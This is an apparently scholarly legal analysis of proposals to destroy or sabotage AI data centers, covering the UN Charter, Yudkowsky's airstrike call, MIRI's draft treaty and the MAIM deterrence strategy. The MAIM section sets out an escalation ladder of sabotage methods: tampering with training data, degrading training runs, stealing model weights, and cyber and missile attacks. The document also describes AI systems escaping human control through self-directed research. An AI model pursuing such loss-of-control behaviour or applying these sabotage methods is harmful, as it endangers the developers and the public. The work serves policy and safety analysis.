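# Legal Bases Claimed in Proposals to Strike Noncompliant AI Data Centers

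## What international law says about striking another state's territory

Under several proposals made since 2023, states should be ready to destroy or disable data centers used to build dangerous artificial intelligence. The targets would be noncompliant data centers, meaning sites doing AI work that an international agreement or a rival state's declared limit forbids. The proposals are motivated mainly by fear of superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a data center will usually be in a foreign country, the host state, so the law on when one state may use force on another's territory applies to all of these proposals.

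Proposals target data centers because the most capable AI models need them. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. The largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, with fast links between them so that they can work on a single job for weeks or months. A cluster of that size draws as much electricity as a city, needs a large cooling plant, and sits in buildings that satellites can photograph. The other ingredients of AI are much harder to hit, since researchers can emigrate and carry code across a border on a memory stick. Destroying a cluster would mostly delay AI development, however, because a finished model fits on ordinary storage and runs on far fewer chips than its training took, and developers can spread training over several smaller sites with some loss of efficiency.

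### The ban on force

The United Nations Charter of 1945, which nearly every state has joined, governs the use of force between states. Under Article 2(4), members may not use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's territory or political independence, or in any way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Because the ban covers force and not only war, it applies to a single air raid even without a declaration of war. It also covers threats, which matters for any proposal that relies on deterrence.

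Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. A striking state might argue that a raid on one data center falls outside the article because it would move no border and topple no government, but the drafting history weighs against this reading. Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, a restatement of the law that an international group of experts began in 2018, traces the phrase to the Australian delegation at the San Francisco conference. The earlier draft had banned force inconsistent with the purposes of the organization, and the phrase was added as an example because Australia wanted the most typical form of aggression spelled out. Graham concedes that the text is ambiguous on its face and that eminent lawyers have long read the Charter's articles on force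 in two different ways. The manual is not binding, but lawyers from both camps agreed on its rules, which include force directed at a state's land, waters or airspace in the ban.

Whether an act amounts to force depends on its scale and nature. On Graham's account, a missile that misses may still be a use of force, and an invasion that nobody resists is one too. A true accident is not, although the victim may not believe it was an accident. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found that American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua violated that country's sovereignty but did not count them as force. A state that flew over a suspect data center without permission would be in much the same legal position.

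Most large data centers belong to companies, but bombing one is still force against the host state, because the ban on force protects the state's territory regardless of who owns the buildings on it. If an American company ran a data center in a Gulf monarchy, a strike on it would be force against the monarchy. The maritime cases Graham collects support this. Force against a drilling rig under a state's jurisdiction falls within Article 2(4), and when the International Court considered which attacks on ships count as attacks on a state, it went by the ship's flag, not its ownership. Graham also extends a state's protection to its ships and aircraft, its embassies, and its military bases and other official installations abroad. A private company's premises are not among these, though a data center that a government itself ran abroad, with the host's permission, might well qualify.

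A striking state cannot get round any of this by refusing to recognize the host's government, or by disputing its borders.

### Whom the rules bind

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, which are called its parties. An agreement capping the size of AI training runs would therefore make a large data center unlawful in a party's territory but have no legal effect on an identical one in a non-party state.

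The UN Charter's ban on force is also customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as obligatory, so it binds even states outside the UN. A state that has not joined an AI treaty keeps the full protection of Article 2(4) against the treaty's members, however many there are.

Graham classifies the "core prohibition" on force as a peremptory norm, which means that any treaty conflicting with it is void. Under the definition Graham takes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the international community of states as a whole must accept that a peremptory norm allows no derogation, and only a later norm of the same rank can change it.

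How much of the ban belongs to that core is less clear. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, adopted 23 conclusions on peremptory norms, with a non-exhaustive list of such norms annexed (*Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*). The list includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Lawyers often reserve "aggression" for serious unlawful force, and on that usage a small raid might breach Article 2(4) without breaching the peremptory rule. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, uses the word more broadly, for any unlawful force against another state's sovereignty, territory or independence. On that usage, the same raid would breach both.

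The list is also weaker evidence than its official origin suggests. As Völkerrechtsblog's *one step forward two steps back* points out, the commission did not apply its own test to each norm, but collected those it had called peremptory in earlier work. Graham has other evidence, including the commission's 1966 statement that the Charter's law on force was a conspicuous example of a peremptory rule, and repeated endorsements by states since. It seems safe to assume that the core of the ban is peremptory. How far that core extends is open to argument, which matters a good deal for any treaty that provides for strikes.

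### The ways past the ban

Graham lists five kinds of force that do not breach Article 2(4). Three are relevant here: self-defense, force authorized by the UN Security Council, and force used with the host state's consent. The other two are the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad, which has nothing to do with data centers, and action by regional bodies, which also needs a Security Council decision.

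Good motives are not a recognized legal basis for using force. The closest existing doctrine to a claim that a strike would save lives worldwide is humanitarian intervention, which holds that a state may use force abroad to stop mass killing. The United Kingdom has proposed criteria for it, but only a few states accept that such a right exists, and D'Alessandra reports that states and experts mostly regard it as unlawful without the Security Council's approval. Preventing a predicted catastrophe is unlikely to justify force when stopping an actual massacre does not clearly do so.

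**Self-defense.** Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means other states may help defend the victim. A state using this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate.

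The main condition for using force in self-defense is an "armed attack", which is more serious than a mere use of force. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court held that a state uses force against another when it arms and trains rebels there, but it declined to treat supplying rebels with weapons as an armed attack. A state can thus suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. A state that faces only a rival's progress in computing has suffered no force at all, so its case is weaker still and depends on a long dispute over how imminent an attack must be to justify self-defense.

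The American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 were aimed partly at a technology program, since their targets included Iran's nuclear facilities. The US administration gave self-defense as one of several reasons. D'Alessandra accepts that the threats it cited were real and persistent, but argues that a threat's existence does not by itself meet the legal standard.

Article 51 can also justify force against the state that strikes, which may have had no lawful ground for its own attack. Destroying a large data center with missiles could well amount to an armed attack on the host state, and the host and its allies would then have a lawful ground for striking back.

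**Security Council authorization.** Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council determines whether a situation threatens or breaches the peace, or whether a state has committed aggression, and decides how to respond. Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or communications. Article 42 lets it use force by air, sea or land if it considers that those measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be inadequate" mean that the Council need not try sanctions before using force.

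Security Council authorization can cover cases that self-defense does not, because a "threat to the peace" requires no armed attack, past or imminent, and no broken treaty. The Council could therefore, in principle, act against a more distant danger. However, a decision needs nine votes in favor, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. States cannot avoid the veto by forming their own group, because Article 53 forbids enforcement action under regional arrangements without the Council's authorization.

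**Consent.** A state may invite foreign forces to act on its soil, as governments fighting an insurgency sometimes do. According to Graham, the consent must come from the state's government and be clear, unequivocal and freely given; the foreign force must stay within the limits of that consent; and the host may withdraw its consent at any time. Only a state can give this consent, so the company that owns a data center cannot. The host's consent also would not cover an attack on a third state's embassy or official installation, because the host cannot waive the rights of others.

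Lawyers describe the effect of consent in two ways. Some treat it as an exception, meaning that the ban on force covers the foreign state's act but consent excuses it. Others, including Graham, place consensual force outside the ban because they think a state acting by invitation is not using force *against* its host. An ordinary invitation leads to the same outcome on either view. The outcome may differ where a peremptory norm is involved, because no excuse can justify breaching one, whereas an act outside the norm needs no excuse. The distinction is hardest to maintain for treaty consent, which a state gives years in advance and may regret by the time of the strike.

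A host state's breach of a treaty is not a fourth legal basis for using force against it. The breach may entitle the injured parties to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding a trade benefit they owe under another agreement. Countermeasures must not involve force.

### Whether force is lawful and how states use it

The rules described so far, known as *jus ad bellum*, govern whether a state may use force at all. A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, governs what a state may attack and by what means once fighting is under way. It applies whenever an armed conflict exists in fact. As D'Alessandra explains, the 1949 Geneva Conventions cover any armed conflict between their parties, even if one side denies that it is at war.

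A strike has to satisfy both bodies of law. A state defending itself against invasion may lawfully fight but can still commit a crime in how it fights. A state with no legal basis for force does not gain one by striking an empty building at night with a precise weapon. Those precautions count only under the second body of law, which also determines which objects are lawful targets. Graham notes that the law of armed conflict and human rights law still apply when the host state consents to a strike.

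A state that uses force unlawfully must stop, give assurances that it will not do so again, and make good the damage. D'Alessandra adds that other states must not assist the aggression or recognize its results, so an ally that lent an airbase for the raid could also be in breach. Leaders face personal criminal liability only for operations on a scale comparable to war, which a single raid would probably not reach. No court can compel a major power to stop, and D'Alessandra observes that the US president and many of his officials seem to regard international law as irrelevant to the use of force. Legality affects whether allies will help and how other states respond more than whether a determined government can strike.

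Three proposals need to be checked against these rules. The first would use strikes to back a treaty. It began with a 2023 call for airstrikes on rogue data centers and took treaty form in a model agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The second, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also from 2025, would have states deter bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. The third would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. For each proposal, the questions are which legal basis it names, if any, which basis the force it contemplates would need, and whether current law provides that basis.

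## The 2023 call for airstrikes and the treaty text that followed

On March 29, 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. An open letter published the same day asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under the conditions of the time, and he listed what states would have to do to prevent that.

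The list began with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and stop all large training runs. They would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. They would immediately make international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and track every GPU sold.

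He turned to force only after this. If intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, states should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should also state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

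The words "outside the agreement" matter a great deal in law because a host state that is not a party breaks no promise by building the cluster. Yudkowsky did not discuss the easier case of a party that cheats. He would also have states act on news that a cluster was under construction, before anyone had trained anything on it and perhaps before those states knew what it was for.

He named no legal basis for the strike, and the article does not mention the UN Charter, self-defense or the Security Council. He justified the strike by the size of the danger, which is not in itself a legal basis. A reader can infer a self-defense argument from his claim that a powerful enough AI built anywhere would kill everyone everywhere.

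### Yudkowsky's clarifications

Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. Some press coverage, such as Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, took the passage on nuclear risk as a preference for nuclear war. He answered in two notes, on March 30 and 31.

In the first note, he responded to the charge of violence. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and an effective treaty may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force and called his own proposal lawful, while granting that lawful force is not always right. By lawful force he evidently meant force that states use openly to uphold a rule, as opposed to attacks by individuals. This distinction answers anyone who thought he was encouraging people to attack AI companies, but it does not settle whether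 one state may bomb another, because states can also use force unlawfully.

In the second note he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and said that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He had meant that states should destroy the data center even if its host threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that retaliation was the nuclear risk in his article. In his example, if the United States, Britain and China believed that large training runs might annihilate their own populations, they would not let Russia finish a cluster, even if they were certain that it would retaliate. He argued that they should announce this well in advance, because both world wars had started through a lack of clarity about what would make countries fight.

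Some of Yudkowsky's defenders described the proposed airstrikes as treaty enforcement. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with limited resources, replied that he was proposing attacks on any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed the treaty.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this in his second note. He agreed that most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He still thought it unavoidable, because a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily could never work. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. In the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who thought Israel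 had made the right decision still rejected the comparison, arguing that the raid was an unlawful use of force and that no treaty had authorized it. The reader added that states had never signed an agreement of this kind to stop nuclear proliferation either. Osirak is evidence that a state can carry out such a strike and survive the consequences, but not that the law allows it.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argued that private violence would not stop AI, and that the force he wanted was "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", much as people know they can stay out of jail by paying their taxes. His example this time was North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. Diplomats, he wrote, should tell North Korea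 that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that it must shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he did not think that possibility should prevent a strike.

He again saw no reason to use nuclear weapons on a data center. In the discussion below *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader recalled an earlier interview in which he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use such weapons. Another reader posted his response, in which he said he had been speaking off the cuff, did not endorse the idea as policy, and had since recanted and apologized.

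Predictability is a virtue in a legal system, but it does not give anyone the right to use force. A blackmailer's threat can also be predictable, and the victim can avoid the harm by paying. A legislature has authority over taxpayers, but the United States and China have no such authority over North Korea. One commenter on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but saw no adequate argument that predictability is what distinguishes states from everyone else.

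### What the MIRI draft forbids

The essay points readers to a draft treaty by Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, and that draft does name a legal basis. It appeared in September 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a slightly different version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with a commentary and a list of precedents for each article. They offer the text as an illustration, which real negotiators would rewrite with expert help, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

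The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed that limit, so a single room could be a noncompliant data center under the draft.

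The draft defines superintelligence as an AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Evidence that a project was trying to build one would be hard to find, so Article II presumes this intent of anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the limits on training. The presumption would cover a company that secretly trained another model the size of DeepSeek-V3, although developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit that low because nobody can tell in advance which training run will be dangerous, and because better algorithms make a run of a given size more capable each year.

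The low limits and the presumption determine how far the provisions on force reach.

### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

Article XII is titled "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action against AI development. To justify such actions, the parties recognize in the first paragraph that the development of superintelligence anywhere on Earth would threaten all of them. They cite states' right to self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and "longstanding precedent", and add that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions".

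Lawyers often use "pre-emptive" for force against an attack that is about to begin. The draft's use of the word requires a wider meaning, because the action is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence, and no AI that could attack anyone would exist yet. In most cases this would be preventive force, directed at a danger that is not yet imminent. The paragraph also omits Article 51's condition that an armed attack occur. Whether self-defense extends that far is a separate question, and the parties' agreement on it does not bind anyone else.

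Paragraph 2 authorizes a party to take Protective Actions where there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the draft's main prohibitions, or "imminently intends" to. The draft applies "imminently" to the forbidden activity rather than to an armed attack, as the law of self-defense does. A plan to start a large training run next week would meet the draft's test even if the resulting model could harm nobody for years.

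The authorization covers both parties and non-parties, which is odd because a state that never joined the agreement cannot violate it. The wording presumably refers to conduct that would be a violation if a party engaged in it.

Under the same paragraph, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. "Outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a party must first try milder steps, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft does not require the party to wait for the Council's answer or to accept a refusal. It also does not appoint anyone to decide beforehand whether a situation is time-sensitive, so the acting state would judge that for itself. Since a training run lasts weeks or months, the state could often claim in good faith that the situation is time-sensitive.

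The third paragraph lists what the measures may include:

- cyber operations to sabotage AI development
- interdiction or seizure of chip clusters above the size limit
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware
- physical disablement of facilities or assets that directly enable AI development

All the examples concern equipment and buildings, not researchers, although the word "include" leaves the list open. The draft treats a computer virus and a missile as differing only in degree and sets the same conditions for both. They may differ under the Charter, because some sabotage might not amount to a use of force.

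Two paragraphs then limit these actions. Parties must minimize harm to civilians and essential services, but only where practical and "subject to mission requirements", which is weak by the standards of the law of armed conflict. They may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The draft prohibits permanent occupation and annexation but does not mention temporary occupation, which might be the only way to remove chips from a hardened site.

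Paragraph 6 requires a public statement when the action begins, or as soon afterwards as security permits. The acting state must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, state the conditions under which it will stop, and commit to stopping once they are met. This would help other governments tell a limited raid from the start of a war. The statement does not replace the report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires of any state acting in self-defense. A state could send the same document to the Council, but the draft does not require it to.

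The action must end without delay if the coalition (the draft's term for the parties acting together) certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, if the host verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or if the acting state decides that the threat has passed. A host state would thus have a way to stop a raid that did not depend on the attacker's judgment. In the website version, an international agency does the certifying, and the text uses two different abbreviations for it, apparently a drafting error.

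Paragraph 8 turns the authorization into something like consent. Parties do not regard measured Protective Actions as provocative, and do not respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. They agree that an action that meets the article's requirements is neither an act of aggression nor a "justification for the use of force". A party would thus give up in advance any right to respond with force to such an action, whether it struck the party's own territory or an ally's. But the promise covers only actions that meet the requirements, so a party that thought a strike disproportionate would consider itself free to respond.

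Under the last paragraph, the Executive Council, the draft's governing body, reviews each Protective Action. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can take the measures available for other violations. In the website version, the Council also reports to a conference of all the parties, but the November paper drops that step. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and its "proactive" decisions need consensus. If a finding of misuse counts as such a decision, which the draft leaves unclear, neither country could be found at fault without its own agreement. The available measures, which are extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware, sanctions, and further Protective Actions, are also poorly suited to these cases. The draft does not provide for compensation, which a state would want if an ally had bombed its power station by mistake.

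### Non-parties, disputes and withdrawal

Article XII works together with Article I, under which each party promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent others from doing so on its territory, and to help, or at least not obstruct, other parties that take "reasonable measures" to stop such work in non-party states. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose nuclear-armed members promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger commitment because they thought even one superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

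A party need only "not impede", so it can meet this duty by standing aside, but even that could be demanding. If American bombers had to cross a party's airspace to reach a data center in a non-party state, closing the airspace might count as impeding them. A party with a defense pact with the target would face a worse conflict of obligations, since its ally could ask for help against an attack that the party had agreed not to impede. The draft does not define "reasonable measures", but the same article later mentions Protective Actions, so a reader can fairly infer that the measures include strikes.

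Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the suspected party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can examine the matter and order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take Protective Actions.

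The Council's power to recommend is limited. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and they note that their own Council's recommendations could go to the same bodies. Only the Security Council could authorize force. A party does not need a recommendation, however, because Article XII lets "a State Party" act by itself. In the commentary, they hope that the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

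The notice, the five-day period and the ruling protect only parties to the treaty, because Article XI covers disputes among them. A non-party has no right to any of these before a strike, even though, unlike the parties, it never agreed that it could be struck. It has only the general steps in Article XII, which do not apply in an emergency.

Leaving the agreement would not free a state from the threat of Protective Actions either. Article XV allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice, but during that year the state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. After that, it remains subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence indicates work toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the NPT and tested a nuclear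 weapon. The Council's authority over a state does not depend on whether the state remains in a particular treaty.

### Self-defense and consent together

The draft therefore adds treaty consent to self-defense as a legal basis for the strike. Paragraph 1 of Article XII invokes a right that states already have under the Charter. If that right covers the strike, the parties need no further permission, and the rest of the article only regulates how they use it. Yet paragraph 2 "authorizes" the strike, and in paragraph 8 the parties accept it in advance. Scher and colleagues do not explain how the two grounds fit together, or whether either would be enough if the other failed.

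The legal basis for a strike depends on whether the host state has joined the agreement. Suppose that the United States, China and Brazil had joined and India had not. If the United States bombed a hidden cluster in Brazil, it could claim both self-defense and Brazil's consent. If the self-defense claim under Article 51 failed, it could still rely on consent, but lawyers would have to decide whether a state can validly consent years in advance. If the United States bombed a cluster in India, it could claim only self-defense. China and Brazil would have promised not to punish the strike, which has practical value for Washington, but they cannot consent on India's behalf, and India would be free to treat the raid as an armed attack.

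The draft treaty therefore adds least for the case Yudkowsky described in 2023, a cluster in a country outside the agreement. It adds to his article an explicit claim of self-defense and limits on the acting state.

### The precedents

Scher and colleagues list several precedents for Article XII. The first is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which they treat as one case of states writing protective action into law. The Iranian precedents are the Security Council's sanctions over Iran's nuclear program; the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation; and the airstrikes of June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and the United States followed nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. The Iraqi precedents are the UN commission that oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons programs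 after the 1991 Gulf War, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing campaign that followed Iraq's obstruction of inspections.

The list mixes cases with different legal positions. Chapter VII gives power to the Security Council, whereas Article XII gives it to any party. The sanctions on Iran came from the Council but involved no force. Stuxnet was covert, so it offers little evidence of what states accept as lawful. The strikes on Iran and Iraq used open force, and their legality is in dispute. None is a treaty in which states agreed in advance that other members might bomb them.

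Scher and colleagues explain at the start of the draft that precedents show a mechanism to be politically and practically feasible. They do not claim that the list proves legality. The examples do show that governments have sabotaged and bombed technology programs that alarmed them. The only problem is in the text of Article XII, which lists "longstanding precedent" alongside Article 51 as a source of the right to self-defense.

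### Why the draft spells out the use of force

Arms control treaties usually do not mention military enforcement, and Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement on superintelligence could also leave it out. The main text of their paper is less explicit than the draft agreement and refers to "other means at their disposal" after diplomacy and sanctions have failed. They give two reasons for being explicit in Article XII. The first is that deterrence is central to whether the agreement works, and states respond better to a threat they understand. The second is that writing the measures down lets the drafters restrict them, through the public statement, the ban on wider war aims and the review.

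Yudkowsky's reasons are similar. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that some treaties exist only on paper and that this one had to be enforced. He also thought that if he had left out force, critics would have said he had not realized somebody might have to enforce it.

The paper's second reason is stronger than it first appears. A treaty that did not mention force would not stop a frightened government from using it, and the other parties would have no agreed standard for judging the strike. But a published right to strike on "credible evidence" could give a pretext to a government that wanted to cripple a rival's industry for other reasons. The draft addresses that danger with a review after the strike, but the two most likely attackers hold vetoes in the reviewing body.

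### The case that an agreement needs no military enforcement

Almost a year before MIRI published its draft, Katzke and Futerman (2024) questioned in *The Manhattan Trap* whether such an agreement would need force. They quoted the airstrike sentence from TIME as an example of the view they opposed. They mainly argued against the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. They accepted its assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. From these they argued that a race would be ruinous even for the leader, who would risk war with a frightened rival, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that could end liberal democracy at home.

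If that is right, states are in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an arms race, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that trusts its rival to hold back therefore does better by holding back too (10 rather than 2), while a state that is sure its rival is racing does better by racing (1 rather than 0).

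The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. If *p* is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the calculation explains why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They also expect it to work fairly well, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centers that other states could observe without inspectors.

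They argue that an agreement would therefore probably need little enforcement, since no state would want to break it as long as it had even limited trust in the others. They accept that a state which built superintelligence would probably provoke a conflict, but they think that once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". In their account, everyone knows that force remains possible, but no treaty has to provide for it.

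The argument depends on leaders agreeing about the danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a government builds superintelligence despite a 10% chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. Verification could remove that fear, but it could not change the mind of a leader who thought the technology safe and expected to profit from it whatever rivals did. Such a leader would face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues address this case when they write that military action must be available against actors who wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. They also point to North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

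Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms made the necessary runs much smaller. States would then find it harder to detect violations and sustain trust. Airstrikes would also be less useful, because there would be no single large cluster to hit.

Neither side of this disagreement settles what the law permits. If Katzke and Futerman are right, states could leave Article XII out of an agreement with little loss and avoid the question of whether such a clause is valid. A party that discovered a secret cluster would then have only the rights that general international law already gives it. Even under the MIRI draft, it would have only those rights against a non-party.

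## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Unlike the MIRI draft, which uses force to back up an agreement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could deter it from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a training data supplier, when the paper came out in March 2025. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without causing its own destruction.

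MAIM involves no agreement, so a data center counts as noncompliant when a rival state decides that the work inside it is too dangerous. Because the host state has not consented to anything, a strike would have the same legal standing as a strike on a non-party under the MIRI draft.

### The threat that MAIM assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it. If it escaped control, it would endanger everyone, including the rival. A rival that kept control could use it to speed up every kind of military research. They mention AI that could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Such advances could leave other nuclear powers unable to deter an attack, giving the superintelligence's owner what they call a "strategic monopoly".

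Their main worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state running such a process at full speed, with the safeguards of 2025, would very probably lose control of it.

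On this premise, a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully does not reassure other states, because the promise might be false and even a sincere one would not prevent an accident. The rival's intentions therefore hardly matter. This is a problem for a claim of self-defense, since a state that loses control of an AI has not decided to attack anyone.

### From espionage to missile strikes

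Hendrycks and colleagues call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks" and place them on an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of increasingly serious steps.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff phones and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
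| Overt cyberattack | Hacking data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI |

Stuxnet is the template for covert sabotage. An insider, perhaps a blackmailed one, could tamper with the training data, or hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, the developer might attribute the result to bad luck.

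Hendrycks and colleagues are more guarded about missiles. They write that some leaders "may contemplate" striking data centers because letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. They attribute this argument to the leaders without developing it, and add that such strikes are "likely unnecessary". They want states to get better at cyberattacks partly to avoid bombing.

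Physical strikes still contribute to deterrence, because a developer cannot easily escape them. In their assessment, no current defense protects an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still hack it, recruit its staff, or sabotage it during the years of construction.

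### Keeping the standoff stable

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union upheld mutual assured destruction (MAD) by limiting their missile defenses, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar restraint over data centers, through formal understandings not to fortify them. They argue that even a rumor of a hardened site could make rivals fear a bid for dominance.

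Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They say states should build large data centers far from cities and stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to regimes or groups that deterrence might not restrain. They want rivals to learn to distinguish a project that could upset the balance of power from a data center that merely runs consumer services. Inspections would help, and an AI inspector might examine code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous model, to protect trade secrets. States could eventually share an off-switch. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

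"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), notes that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. A government that accepted inspections under such pressure might later dispute them, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force. The validity of an inspection treaty would therefore depend partly on whether the threat behind it was lawful.

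### Prediction and permission

The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* names no legal basis for any step on its escalation ladder and does not mention the UN Charter, self-defense or the Security Council. Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss there whether a maiming attack is "justified", but they mean whether the target really is a destabilizing project, which inspections could help establish.

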